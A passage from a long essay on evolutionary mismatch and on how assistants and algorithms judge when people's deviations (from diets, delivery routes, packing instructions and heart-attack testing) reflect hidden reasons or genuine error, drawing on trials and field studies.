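Stories like this are easy to invent, so Li and colleagues also list what a researcher must show. She must identify what the mechanism was for, what rule it follows, and which cues it evolved to use. She must show that it is an adaptation, an inherited trait that develops reliably across the species and that selection kept for that purpose. She must also show that either the cues or the consequences of the behaviour have changed. She doesn't have to prove harm, because a mismatch can be harmless, and a distressing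 tendency such as anxiety can come from a mechanism that is working properly.

Depression after childbirth shows why a plausible story isn't enough. It may be a mismatch, since new mothers today often lack the family support, sunlight and exercise their ancestors had. Or it may be an adaptation that makes a mother invest less in a child when conditions for raising it are poor. Both hypotheses predict more depression among mothers with little support, and Li and colleagues report that the correlations found so far fit both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test a prediction on which they differ.

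The claim about sweetness is stronger because it includes both a purpose and a rule, and the supply of sugar has obviously changed. The rule is the part most open to doubt, but experiments on what people eat can test it.

### What modern food does to appetite

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had 20 adults live in a hospital research unit for 28 days. The participants got ultra-processed food (industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives) for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers designed the two sets of meals to offer similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre. They offered participants about twice as many calories as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

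Participants ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in those two weeks, and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. Since everyone ate both diets in random order and the researchers controlled what was available, the food almost certainly caused the difference. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* (2026) advises caution in projecting from such a short trial to long-term weight. The gap was also a little smaller, at 459 kilocalories a day, when Hall and colleagues compared only the second week of each diet.

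The details don't fit the sweetness explanation well. Participants ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets (93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the other) and rated the meals about equally pleasant. The extra calories came from fat and from carbohydrates other than sugar. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food had about 85% more calories per gram. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may eat more soft food before they feel full.

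*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data to see which foods people chose. On the unprocessed diet, people ate large helpings of fruit and vegetables and left richer foods such as pasta, steak and potatoes, which is not what we would expect if they simply sought energy. Their meals weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed ones but contained fewer calories.

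Brunstrom and colleagues suspect that people also seek vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed meals, the best sources of vitamin A were carrots and spinach, which are bulky and low in calories. In the ultra-processed meals, the best sources were French toast sticks and pancakes, which also supply a lot of calories. If the researchers are right, there is still a mismatch, but it is that people's appetite for vitamins no longer limits how much they eat. They stress that they were reanalysing data collected for another purpose, and that the pattern is not direct evidence about mechanisms.

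*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) describes UPDATE, a longer trial outside the hospital. The researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight or obese adults in England who normally got at least half their calories from ultra-processed products. They assigned each person to eat a minimally processed diet for eight weeks and an ultra-processed one for eight weeks, in random order, with four weeks in between. Both diets followed the UK government's healthy eating advice. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points.

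An assistant shouldn't read this as proof that one diet is better for everybody. *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes* (2026) reports that the greater weight loss didn't bring broadly better results for the heart and metabolism, and that LDL cholesterol fell more on the ultra-processed diet. People rated the flavours of the minimally processed food lower, and all ten who dropped out partway through a diet were on the minimally processed one. Some of them may have decided that losing an extra 1% of their weight wasn't worth it.

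Both trials are good evidence that the kind of food on offer changes how much people eat, which is useful to anyone who wants to eat less. They don't prove the evolutionary explanation. An evolved appetite for energy or for vitamins could explain the 508 kilocalories, but so could the fact that soft, dense food is quick to eat. A direct test of the rule about sweetness would vary the food's sweetness while holding its texture and calories fixed. Even that test could show only that people follow the rule today, not why they acquired it.

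### Alarms set for an older world

Mismatch can also affect how readily people react to danger, and here a short calculation shows exactly what has become outdated. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out *error management theory* mathematically. The theory starts from the fact that one of the two possible errors usually does more harm than the other. Someone who jumps away from a stick wastes a little energy, but someone who ignores a snake may die.

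Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed danger cost $R$, and let $p$ be the probability of danger. Reacting is wasted with probability $1-p$, so it costs $1-p$ on average. Not reacting costs $pR$ on average. Reacting is therefore better whenever

$$pR > 1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, reacting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. If it does 10 times as much harm, the threshold is about 9%.

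In one of Haselton and Nettle's examples, there are nine sticks for every snake, and ignoring a snake can be up to 50 times as harmful as fleeing from a stick. At that ratio, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a snake is above about 2%. It should therefore flee even from a shape that looks five times more typical of a stick than of a snake. It will usually be fleeing from a stick, but this threshold minimizes the total harm from its errors.

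Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to panic, pain, cough and fever. Suppose running from a noise uses 100 calories and prevents a lion attack that would do harm equal to losing 10,000. Running is worthwhile if the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse divides 100 by 10,000, without the extra 1 in the formula above, because running uses 100 calories even when the lion is real. If there is a lion, staying put is therefore worse than running by 9,900 calories, so $R$ is 99 and the two formulas agree. For noises right at the threshold, 99 of every 100 escapes are false alarms, even though the animal's response is working properly.

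Suppose evolution set the alarm when $R$ was 100, and medicine has since reduced it to 10. Someone hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, each with a 5% chance of being a snake. When $R$ was 100, ignoring them all would have meant a loss of 5,000, and reacting to them all a loss of 950. With $R$ at 10, reacting still means a loss of 950, but ignoring them means a loss of only 500. She still reacts whenever the chance of a snake is between 1% and 9%, although she would now do better to keep walking. Redoing the calculation would give her the same answer as long as she used 100 for $R$.

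Before an assistant tells the walker this, it should check that the old ratio no longer applies to her. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) found in a model and a behavioural experiment that when one error is currently more harmful than another, people make the less harmful error more often to avoid the more harmful one. They add that the effects of an evolved bias may be hard to detect. A walker who jumps at a 5% chance of a snake may be five hours from the nearest hospital, so $R$ is still 100 for her.

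McKay and Efferson distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. If a walker correctly puts the chance of a snake at 5% and jumps anyway, an assistant could only tell her about the consequences of jumping or not jumping. If she is convinced that every stick is a snake, the assistant can tell her the actual odds.

Suppressing a protective response can also be risky. Nesse explains that doctors can often relieve coughs and fevers safely because the body tends to respond more strongly than necessary, but suppressing a patient's cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2016) cites evidence that people with unusually low anxiety survive less well than people with moderate anxiety, partly because they have more accidents as young adults. An assistant that persuaded people to ignore 99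 false alarms and one real one could do more harm than good.

### The same dessert for three people

Appetite can work in a similar way. Turning down food one later needs is like ignoring a real danger, and eating food one doesn't need is like a false alarm. Suppose this explains the taste for sugar and fat, and that Nina, Omar and Rosa each order the same chocolate cake after lunch.

Nina told her assistant last month that she wants to eat less, and she has regretted most of the desserts she has eaten since. The assistant has good reason to remind her of her plan, or to suggest a café that doesn't display its cakes by the till. If she has asked it to order for her and leave out dessert, it can do that. Its reason is her aim and her record of regret, and it would have the same reason if her habit came from advertising instead of an evolved taste.

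Omar loves sweet things. He knows roughly how many calories are in a slice of cake and how eating it affects his weight, and he thinks it is worth it. If his AI assistant has seen a blood test that he hasn't, it should tell him the result. Otherwise it has nothing to correct, since he could learn why humans evolved a taste for sugar and still choose to eat the cake.

Rosa misses dinner one day in four and doesn't know whether she will eat tonight. Suppose going hungry after refusing the cake would be 20 times as bad for her as eating cake she didn't need. The formula then makes the cake worthwhile if her chance of missing dinner is above about 5%, and hers is 25%. Johnson et al. (2013) make a similar point about risk-taking, noting that behaviour that suits an animal with plenty of food may not suit one threatened with starvation. Rosa's food supply is still uncertain, as it was when the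 taste for sugar and fat evolved, so her choice has an environmental cause. An assistant could help her by finding a nearby food bank, but talking her out of the cake would harm her.

A preference learner that observed only the choices made in the café would record the same choice three times. If its designer had listed the taste for sugar as a known bias, the learner would discount all three equally. It would be right about Nina, but only because she happens to want what the designer assumed everyone wants.

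### From an old origin to a present mistake

The argument for correcting all three is that the taste for sugar and fat evolved for scarcity, scarcity is over, and so the taste is an error. Rosa's case shows that scarcity may not be over for a particular person. Even where it is over, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a tendency becomes an error when it stops doing what it evolved to do.

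The taste for sugar and fat evolved because it helped people leave descendants, but hardly anyone eats dessert for that reason. Li and colleagues classify mismatches by their effect on reproduction and, separately, by their effect on the person. Eating a lot of processed sugar is bad for both. Contraception reduces reproduction, which is why couples who don't want children use it. If a tendency were an error whenever it no longer served its evolved purpose, these couples' desire for each other would be an error too. Conversely, favouring relatives at work may still help a person's genes to spread, but it doesn't help a business if the relatives are less qualified.

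Keith Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) centers on this gap between what serves a person's genes and what serves the person. He argued that people should pursue their own aims where the two conflict. Omar's pleasure is therefore not a mistake just because the taste behind it evolved for conditions that no longer exist. Being natural doesn't justify a habit either, so Nina couldn't defend one she wants to lose on that ground.

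The origin of a tendency matters if the person is relying on it as evidence. Someone who feels afraid of a rustle usually also feels that danger is likely, and she should trust that feeling less if it evolved in a place with many more snakes. The same goes for a vague sense that she should eat now because there may be no food later. Omar orders cake because he likes it, and liking cake isn't a prediction about whether there will be food. If he ordered it because he felt that food might run out, the full supermarket across the road would be evidence against that feeling. For an assistant, an evolutionary account is most useful as a hint about which facts to check, such as how many snakes there are or whether there will be dinner.

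A better objection to Omar's dessert doesn't depend on evolution. Hall's participants ate 508 more kilocalories a day on an ultra-processed diet without rating their meals as significantly more pleasant. If Omar is like them, some of what he eats adds weight but no extra enjoyment, and "I like it" doesn't justify that part. An assistant could tell him so and suggest food he would like just as much. It might not find any, because people in the UPDATE trial preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed food, but Omar could try both and compare.

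### Habits learned in a harsh childhood

Li and colleagues note that new environments can also create developmental mismatches, which arise within one lifetime, and mention undernourishment before birth. The psychologists Willem Frankenhuis and Carolina de Weerth argued in 2013 that growing up under stress may shape the mind to cope with harsh conditions as well as impair it. For example, a child in a violent home may become very quick to notice anger. That skill is useful in the home, but an assistant helping the person later would need to judge whether it is still useful.

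Suppose that when she was a child, raised voices led to violence one time in five, and that staying in the room when violence followed was 50 times as bad as leaving needlessly. Her threshold for leaving was then about a 2% chance of violence, so she was right to leave. As an adult she still leaves, although quarrels in her present home turn violent less than one time in a thousand. Being hit would be just as bad now, so her threshold can stay the same. But she needs to update her estimate of the danger, and in principle she could do that herself.

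In practice she may not get the chance. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety* argues that individuals who learn sensibly can still end up too anxious, depending on their experiences. Someone who walks out of every quarrel, for example, never sees how the quarrels end. An assistant or a friend could give her the information she has been avoiding.

Habits learned in childhood are more likely to suit a person's present life than tastes that evolved in the Stone Age, because childhood is much more recent and many people still live in conditions like those they grew up in. Someone who learned as a child to leave when voices rise is right to keep doing so if she works in a bar where one argument in twenty ends in a fight. An adviser who told her that the danger was all in her past would put her at risk. Similarly, someone who grew up with empty cupboards may keep far more food than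 she seems to need because her brother has no steady income and turns up hungry at the end of most months. An assistant that could see her steady salary but didn't know about her brother might conclude that she was still preparing for shortages that ended years ago.

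## Delivery drivers who leave the computed route

An assistant that doesn't know about the hungry brother is missing a fact, but software can also go wrong with all its facts correct if its objective leaves out something that matters. Delivery routes are a good place to look for this because researchers can compare the order in which drivers made their stops with the fastest order a computer can find.

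Finding that order is the *travelling salesman problem*. If $c_{ij}$ is the travel time from stop $i$ to stop $j$, the software looks for the sequence of stops $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} c_{s_k s_{k+1}}$$

Ten stops allow 3,628,800 sequences, and a van may make 150 stops. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) gave a laptop one second for each of 1,107 real Amazon routes, and the laptop found the fastest sequence for 1,058 of them. No driver can match that planning, so the software should correct her under the opening section's simple rule.

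Drivers often leave the computed route. Amazon, quoted by Cook and colleagues, attributes this to drivers' knowledge of which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. Drivers may also know that an office accepts parcels only after nine, or that the next parcel is at the back of the van behind forty others. A table of average travel times contains hardly any of this information.

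### A computed route that saves three minutes

Suppose a driver has parcels for a bakery, an office, and a flat round the corner from the bakery. The software sends her to the bakery, then the office, then the flat on her way back to the depot, which takes 22 minutes of travel. She would rather park once near the bakery, walk to the flat and back, and then drive to the office. Her route takes 25 minutes of travel, including the walk.

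The office has a loading bay, but finding a space near the bakery takes about six minutes. The software's route requires two of these searches and hers requires one, so the totals are 34 minutes for the software's route and 31 for hers. If a search takes $p$ minutes, her route is better whenever

$$25+p<22+2p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>3$$

Extra computation wouldn't reveal this, because repeating the comparison would still show that 22 is less than 25. But early in the morning, when she can find a space in one minute, the computed route is faster, taking 24 minutes instead of 26.

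Her hidden rationale is an *omitted objective*, something that matters but is left out of the software's calculation. Parking is an easy case because the company can measure it in minutes and add it to the calculation. But suppose she drives an extra three minutes to avoid reversing down a lane full of schoolchildren. Someone then has to decide how many minutes the extra safety is worth, and travel data can't settle that. The driver and the company may also want different things. If she likes to finish near her home, the detour benefits her but not her employer, and whether it is a mistake depends on whose aims the software serves.

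### Learning to imitate experienced drivers

In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to build programs that plan routes as experienced drivers would. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Competitors trained their programs on 6,112 of these routes. The organizers tested the 45 final entries on the other 3,072, all of which Amazon rated as high quality.

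A program received the stops on each test route and had to predict the order in which the driver visited them. Its score combined two measures of how far its order differed from the driver's, one of which accounted for travel times. A perfect match scored 0. Cook and colleagues found that, on their 1,107 routes, random orders scored 0.915 on average and the fastest orders 0.070, so the drivers' routes had a lot in common with the fastest ones.

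Cook and colleagues won with a score of 0.0248, ahead of 0.0353 for the runners-up. Their program looked for a fast route that also followed patterns they had found in the drivers' routes. Most obviously, drivers usually finished one of Amazon's small planning zones, with about seven stops each, before starting the next. Imposing this pattern on the fastest routes made them 3.5% longer but improved the score from 0.070 to 0.049. Drivers also tended to sweep through a row of zones in one direction and return through the next row in the other. With rules like these, and some of the zone order copied from similar past routes, the score on the 1,107 routes improved to about 0.020. When Cook and colleagues gave the program each driver's actual order of zones, the score fell to about 0.005, so most of the difference between the drivers' routes and the fastest routes was in the order of the zones.

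Customers' requested delivery times explained little of why drivers left the fastest route. Cook and colleagues estimate that drivers missed 647 requested times, only slightly fewer than the 667 to 695 missed by computed routes that ignored the requests. Few stops had a requested time that affected the route, and drivers may still have known about opening hours that weren't in the data.

The drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time than the fastest ones. The difference was about 23 minutes, or about nine and a half seconds for each of roughly 147 stops. Merchán and colleagues give averages of 3.6 hours for travel and 4.5 hours for work at the stops, so travel took up less than half of the working day. If the drivers' order saved ten seconds per stop on parking or finding parcels, it was faster overall.

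Amazon's routing challenge couldn't show whether drivers' deviations improved their routes. Programs earned points for resembling drivers, so copying a bad habit earned as much as copying a good one. Amazon's quality ratings took driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity into account, but they applied to whole routes, not to each deviation. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the challenge ignored a route's total cost, one of the industry's main concerns, and proposes weighing cost against drivers' preferences.

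It is also unclear how many of the patterns came from the drivers. Amazon drew up the zones and gave drivers a computed route to start from, but it didn't release those routes to contestants. Cook and colleagues concede that their program may have recovered Amazon's planning rather than the drivers' changes to it. For example, if the warehouse packs each zone's parcels together, it makes sense for drivers to finish a zone before moving on, but Amazon would know that too.

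### Couriers who go to the nearest stop

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, found much larger departures in Shanghai. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they calculated the fastest order of stops for 54,390 routes of up to 19 stops. By their estimates, the median route took 54% longer than it would have in its fastest order.

The couriers chose the same next stop as the computer 47% of the time. Agreement was 65% with two parcels left, but below 30% with 14 or more. Distance influenced their choices more than travel time did, even though couriers run short of time. They seem to have planned only about a step ahead, going to a nearby stop even when this made the rest of the route longer.

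There is good evidence that the drivers weren't avoiding traffic jams that the computer didn't know about. If they had been, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul argue, the routes with the largest detours should have taken less time than predicted. Instead, the median route took 51% longer than predicted, and the size of the detour did not correlate with the prediction error. But the researchers had no data on customers or parcels, so they couldn't rule out that some detours suited a customer who was home only at noon.

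Experience made little difference to the typical route. The median excess was 54% for couriers who had worked more than 11 days and 55% for the others, though the experienced couriers had fewer extremely slow routes. But 11 days is little experience, and some of the Amazon drivers had done the job for years.

The 54% may also be too high, because a computer that picks the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too low. Suppose 100 possible routes would each take 60 minutes, but the estimates are off by up to ten minutes in either direction. The computer will choose a route with an estimate of only a little over 50 minutes, and a courier who takes any other route will usually seem to be wasting time. This makes detours look worse than they are, though it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

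*Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) applied neural networks to more than 20,000 routes, with a Norwegian logistics company in mind, and reports predictions 19% more accurate than earlier methods. A planner could use these predictions to find routes that drivers are likely to change, but they don't show whether the changes are good, because drivers may deviate predictably out of bad habit as well as for good reasons.

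### Comparing results with and without the override

A company can test whether departures help by accepting some at random and overruling the others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations.

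George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the trial, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. A random selection of stores followed the tool, while other stores kept the products that the buyers wanted to keep. The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market, but reduced it by 5.77% overall because most of the products were older.

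New parts have no sales history for the tool to use, but buyers hear from suppliers how the parts are selling to car dealers, who handle repairs under warranty. This explanation comes from interviews, so it is less certain than the effect on profit. If the retailer had looked only at the overall result, it might have overruled its buyers on everything and lost their advantage with new parts. It would probably do better to trust the buyers on new parts and the tool on older ones, although the trial didn't test that combination.

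In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Jiankun Sun and three co-authors studied packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. Software specified which box to use and how to arrange the items to waste as little space as possible. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which made packing slower. Sun and colleagues distinguish between packers who had a better solution because they knew more than the software and packers who couldn't or didn't want to follow complicated instructions exactly.

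They then wrote a version of the software that predicted when a packer was likely to switch and prescribed a larger box from the start. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among packages the software expected packers to switch, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the new version might use more box material but would save more by avoiding delays, with possible savings of over $2.6 million a year.

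The old software accounted for space but not the packer's time. So even when a packer switched boxes only because she found a tight arrangement difficult, her switch revealed a demand on her time that the software had left out. Her difficulty is an internal limit, but even if software calculates the perfect arrangement, she still has to pack the box. A sensible plan takes that limit into account, as with Beth's weakness for doughnuts. Her switches may still have been bad decisions under the old system, because starting with one box and changing to another wastes time. That may be why the larger box helped only when the software chose it first.

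### What a repeated deviation is evidence of

If experienced people keep departing from a plan in the same way, they are unlikely to be making random mistakes. Something missing from the software's model is probably influencing them, but that something could be a habit. The Shanghai couriers' preference for nearby stops is also a regular pattern.

Watching a driver repeat the same behaviour may not show why she does it. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that she visits the flat early because parking is difficult and that she does so out of habit. Seeing her do this on fifty busy mornings doesn't help the assistant tell which is right, because she would do it for either reason. Now suppose the street is empty on a public holiday, and there is a 90% chance that she takes the computed route if parking is her reason, but a 10% chance if it is habit. If she takes it, the probability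 that parking is her reason rises from 50% to 90%.

Where drivers deviate also helps explain why they do it. If several drivers follow their computed routes everywhere except on one street, the software has probably missed something about that street. If they deviate in every district, and more often when they have many parcels left, the difficulty of planning is a better explanation. Both causes can also be present at once. The Shanghai couriers favoured short distances even more strongly in the evening rush hour, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest that they may have been guarding against traffic jams.

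A driver with a real reason to leave the computed route can still give that reason too much weight. If she believes that finding a space near the bakery takes six minutes and it actually takes two, the computed route is faster, at 26 minutes compared with 27 for hers. The company could time some searches and tell her the result. It could also include the measured time in the software's calculation, and then she might have no reason to leave the route.

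Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul propose showing drivers only two or three good options for the next stop, though they say this needs testing first. Drivers would keep some choice but couldn't make a very bad one. This is close to overriding them, since a driver can't choose a stop she isn't shown. On a route with 100 parcels, a driver parked near the bakery might not be shown the flat, even though she could deliver to it from there. She would then drive away, come back an hour later and look for another space, and the company's records would show that she had followed the recommended route.

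## Emergency doctors who disagree with an algorithm

Unlike a driver and her employer, who may want different things from a route, people in an emergency department mostly agree on the aim. They want to find and treat the seriously ill without putting everyone else through needless tests. So when a doctor departs from an algorithm's recommendation, the main question is whether she has information about the patient that the algorithm lacks, or has misjudged the risk.

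In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a person knowing something that an equation leaves out. The equation uses a professor's age, field and personality to give a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the equation after that, however well it has worked before, because the broken leg is a hidden rationale for overruling it.

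But people can easily persuade themselves that they have found a broken leg. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. That is true if we know something else relevant about him. If all we know is that every delinquent is different, we have no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

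Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) stress in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that an expert can have real information and still predict worse than a formula. Suppose Meehl's equation is right on 90 evenings out of 100. A friend of the professor corrects four of its ten errors because she knows about the leg and a few similar facts. On eight other evenings she overrules it on a hunch and is wrong. She is right on 86 evenings, so comparing accuracy would favour ignoring her, and her four good corrections would be lost.

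### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for both good and bad departures in 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital. Doctors there had to decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery, the cause of a heart attack.

Prompt treatment, usually with a small metal tube called a stent that reopens the artery, greatly improves survival. But the symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux can also cause. Doctors can estimate the risk with two simple tests, an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a substance that damaged heart muscle releases. To confirm a blockage, a cardiologist has to pass an instrument into the arteries, which costs tens of thousands of dollars and can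 cause kidney failure or a stroke. Some patients first have a stress test, which is cheaper and checks how the heart responds to exertion. Doctors ordered a stress test, the invasive procedure or both after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients tested went on to have a stent or heart surgery.

In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor orders a test when her estimate of the risk is above some threshold:

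$$h(X,Z) > t$$

Here $X$ is what the hospital's records contain and $Z$ is what only she can observe, such as how the patient looks. If she earns money from each test, she may set $t$ too low and test too many low-risk patients. But if her estimates are accurate, she will still test the high-risk ones. If she tests low-risk patients but not high-risk ones, payment alone can't explain it, and her estimates are probably inaccurate.

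To find such patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict whether a test would lead to treatment. It used 16,405 variables available when a patient arrived, including age, past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main complaint. They then checked it on patients who weren't in the training data. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% needed treatment, compared with 55% of the highest tenth.

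On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, well below the commonly used limit of $150,000. But the figure was $1,352,466 for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and $318,603 for the next fifth. By the $150,000 standard, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. The doctors may have had private reasons for ordering these tests, but the tests rarely found a blockage.

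### Results that exist only for tested patients

It was harder to show that doctors tested too few high-risk patients. They tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group, but leaving the others untested wasn't necessarily a mistake. The algorithm had learned from the test results of patients whom doctors chose to test, perhaps because of something that wasn't in the records. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcomes needed to check a prediction exist only for the cases that people selected.

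In an invented example, 100 patients have identical records, and a doctor notices that 20 of them are pale and sweating. She tests those 20 and finds eight blockages. Only one of the other 80 has a blockage. An algorithm trained on the records and test results would apply the 40% rate to everyone and predict 32 blockages among the 80 she didn't test, which makes it seem that she missed 32 patients when she missed one.

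The hospital's doctors were also making good use of information the algorithm lacked. Taken at face value, the algorithm's predictions implied 2,738 blockages among untested high-risk patients, about ten times the 266 that testing had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. They then trained a version that also used ECGs, which doctors see but the main algorithm did not include. Among patients with an ECG on file, the new version's risk estimates were lower than the main algorithm's for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

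Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the algorithm only to pick out patients whom doctors might have missed, then counted late diagnoses of heart attack, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among them over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, so the doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next group. Together, these two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients. Far fewer of them would have come to harm if the doctors had been right to think they were safe.

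The doctors might instead have realized that these patients were in danger but considered them too frail to treat. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients with obvious signs of frailty. They also point out that a doctor who suspects a blockage will order an ECG even for someone she can't treat with a stent, because the result affects which drugs to give and how closely to monitor the patient. The rate of adverse events was 7.5% among the highest-risk quarter of untested patients and 4.3% among those in that group who hadn't even had an ECG. The lower rate suggests that doctors' private reasons explain part of the gap, but it is still more than twice the clinical threshold.

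The third piece of evidence comes from when patients arrived. Staff on some shifts sent more patients for testing than staff on others, though the patients had similar risks. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. But among the highest-risk fifth, the chance of dying within a year was about 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a fall of about a third. If high-testing shifts had simply provided better care overall, other patients should have benefited too.

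The size of this effect is hard to believe. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts that tested most, and 5.8% on the quarter that tested least. Together, the figures imply that about one death was prevented for every ten extra tests, in a group where fewer than 8% of people would otherwise have died within the year. The comparison is rough because the study grouped the shifts differently in the two calculations. The extra tests may also have gone to the sickest people in the group, but the true benefit is probably smaller than these figures imply.

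The amount of undertesting is also uncertain, with estimates of the missing tests ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number that doctors performed. But the three pieces of evidence, which have different weaknesses, all suggest that doctors overlooked some patients who needed a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both too much and too little testing in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, although those records had no ECGs and no information about shifts.

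### Too simple a picture of risk

To find out why doctors misjudged the risk, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of risk models with more and more variables. The model that best predicted which patients would turn out to need treatment had 224 variables, while the one that best matched the doctors' decisions had only 49. The extra risk information in the larger model helped predict test results but not whom the doctors tested, so the doctors don't seem to have used it. They weighted most of the 49 variables roughly correctly.

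This looks like an internal limit. A doctor with a full waiting room can't weigh 224 facts about each patient, and a rule based on a few dozen may be close to the best she can manage. The study didn't measure how much effort a more complicated rule would take, so it can't show that the doctors were resource-rational. But an assistant can weigh all 224 facts with very little computation, and the patient doesn't benefit from the simpler rule.

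Some of the errors don't fit this explanation. Doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain is the textbook symptom of a heart attack, and giving it less weight wouldn't take more effort, so this seems closer to plain error. A doctor might also order the test because she fears being blamed for missing a textbook case, but then the test would protect her more than the patient.

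Telling doctors to order fewer tests would not solve the problem. On low-testing shifts, doctors cut testing of low-risk patients from 3.0% to 0.4%, but they cut it almost as sharply for the high-risk patients who needed it most. In a cautious simulation of better choices, the number of tests fell by 47%, yet 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently don't test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest giving the predictions to doctors, who can combine them with what they know. This seems right, because the doctor and the algorithm make different mistakes. If an assistant warns a doctor about a patient she hadn't been worried about, she can order an ECG within minutes, and it may show that the warning was wrong. If the assistant could overrule her and send patients straight for an invasive test, the test would expose some of them to a risk of stroke when an ECG would have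 ruled out the suspected problem.

### Two patients with the same record

The evidence about heart attacks depended on knowing a lot about heart attacks, such as when doctors order an ECG. Alur and colleagues propose a test that could apply to many kinds of prediction. It asks whether a person's judgements still predict outcomes among cases that look the same to the algorithm. Let $X$ be the recorded information, $\hat{Y}$ the person's judgement and $Y$ the outcome. The hypothesis to reject is

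$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

In words, once we know what is in the record, the person's judgement gives us no further information about the outcome.

Suppose two people arrive with bleeding in the stomach, and their records are identical. Any algorithm that uses only the records must make the same prediction for both. The doctor admits the first patient, who then needs an emergency procedure, and sends home the second, who recovers without one. If she had known nothing beyond the records, she would have been just as likely to send home the patient who needed the procedure and admit the one who didn't, so she would have had a 50% chance of choosing correctly by luck.

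One pair proves very little, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose there are ten pairs in which the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes also differed. If she was guessing, the chance that she would get at least nine of the ten the right way round is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Pairs in which both patients had the same outcome, or in which she made the same decision for both, don't count. If there are too few exact matches, the test can pair patients whose records are merely similar, but then the differences in their records might explain why she treated them differently.

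Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 people who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin level. The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed a procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and readmitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

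| Who decides | Patients admitted | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

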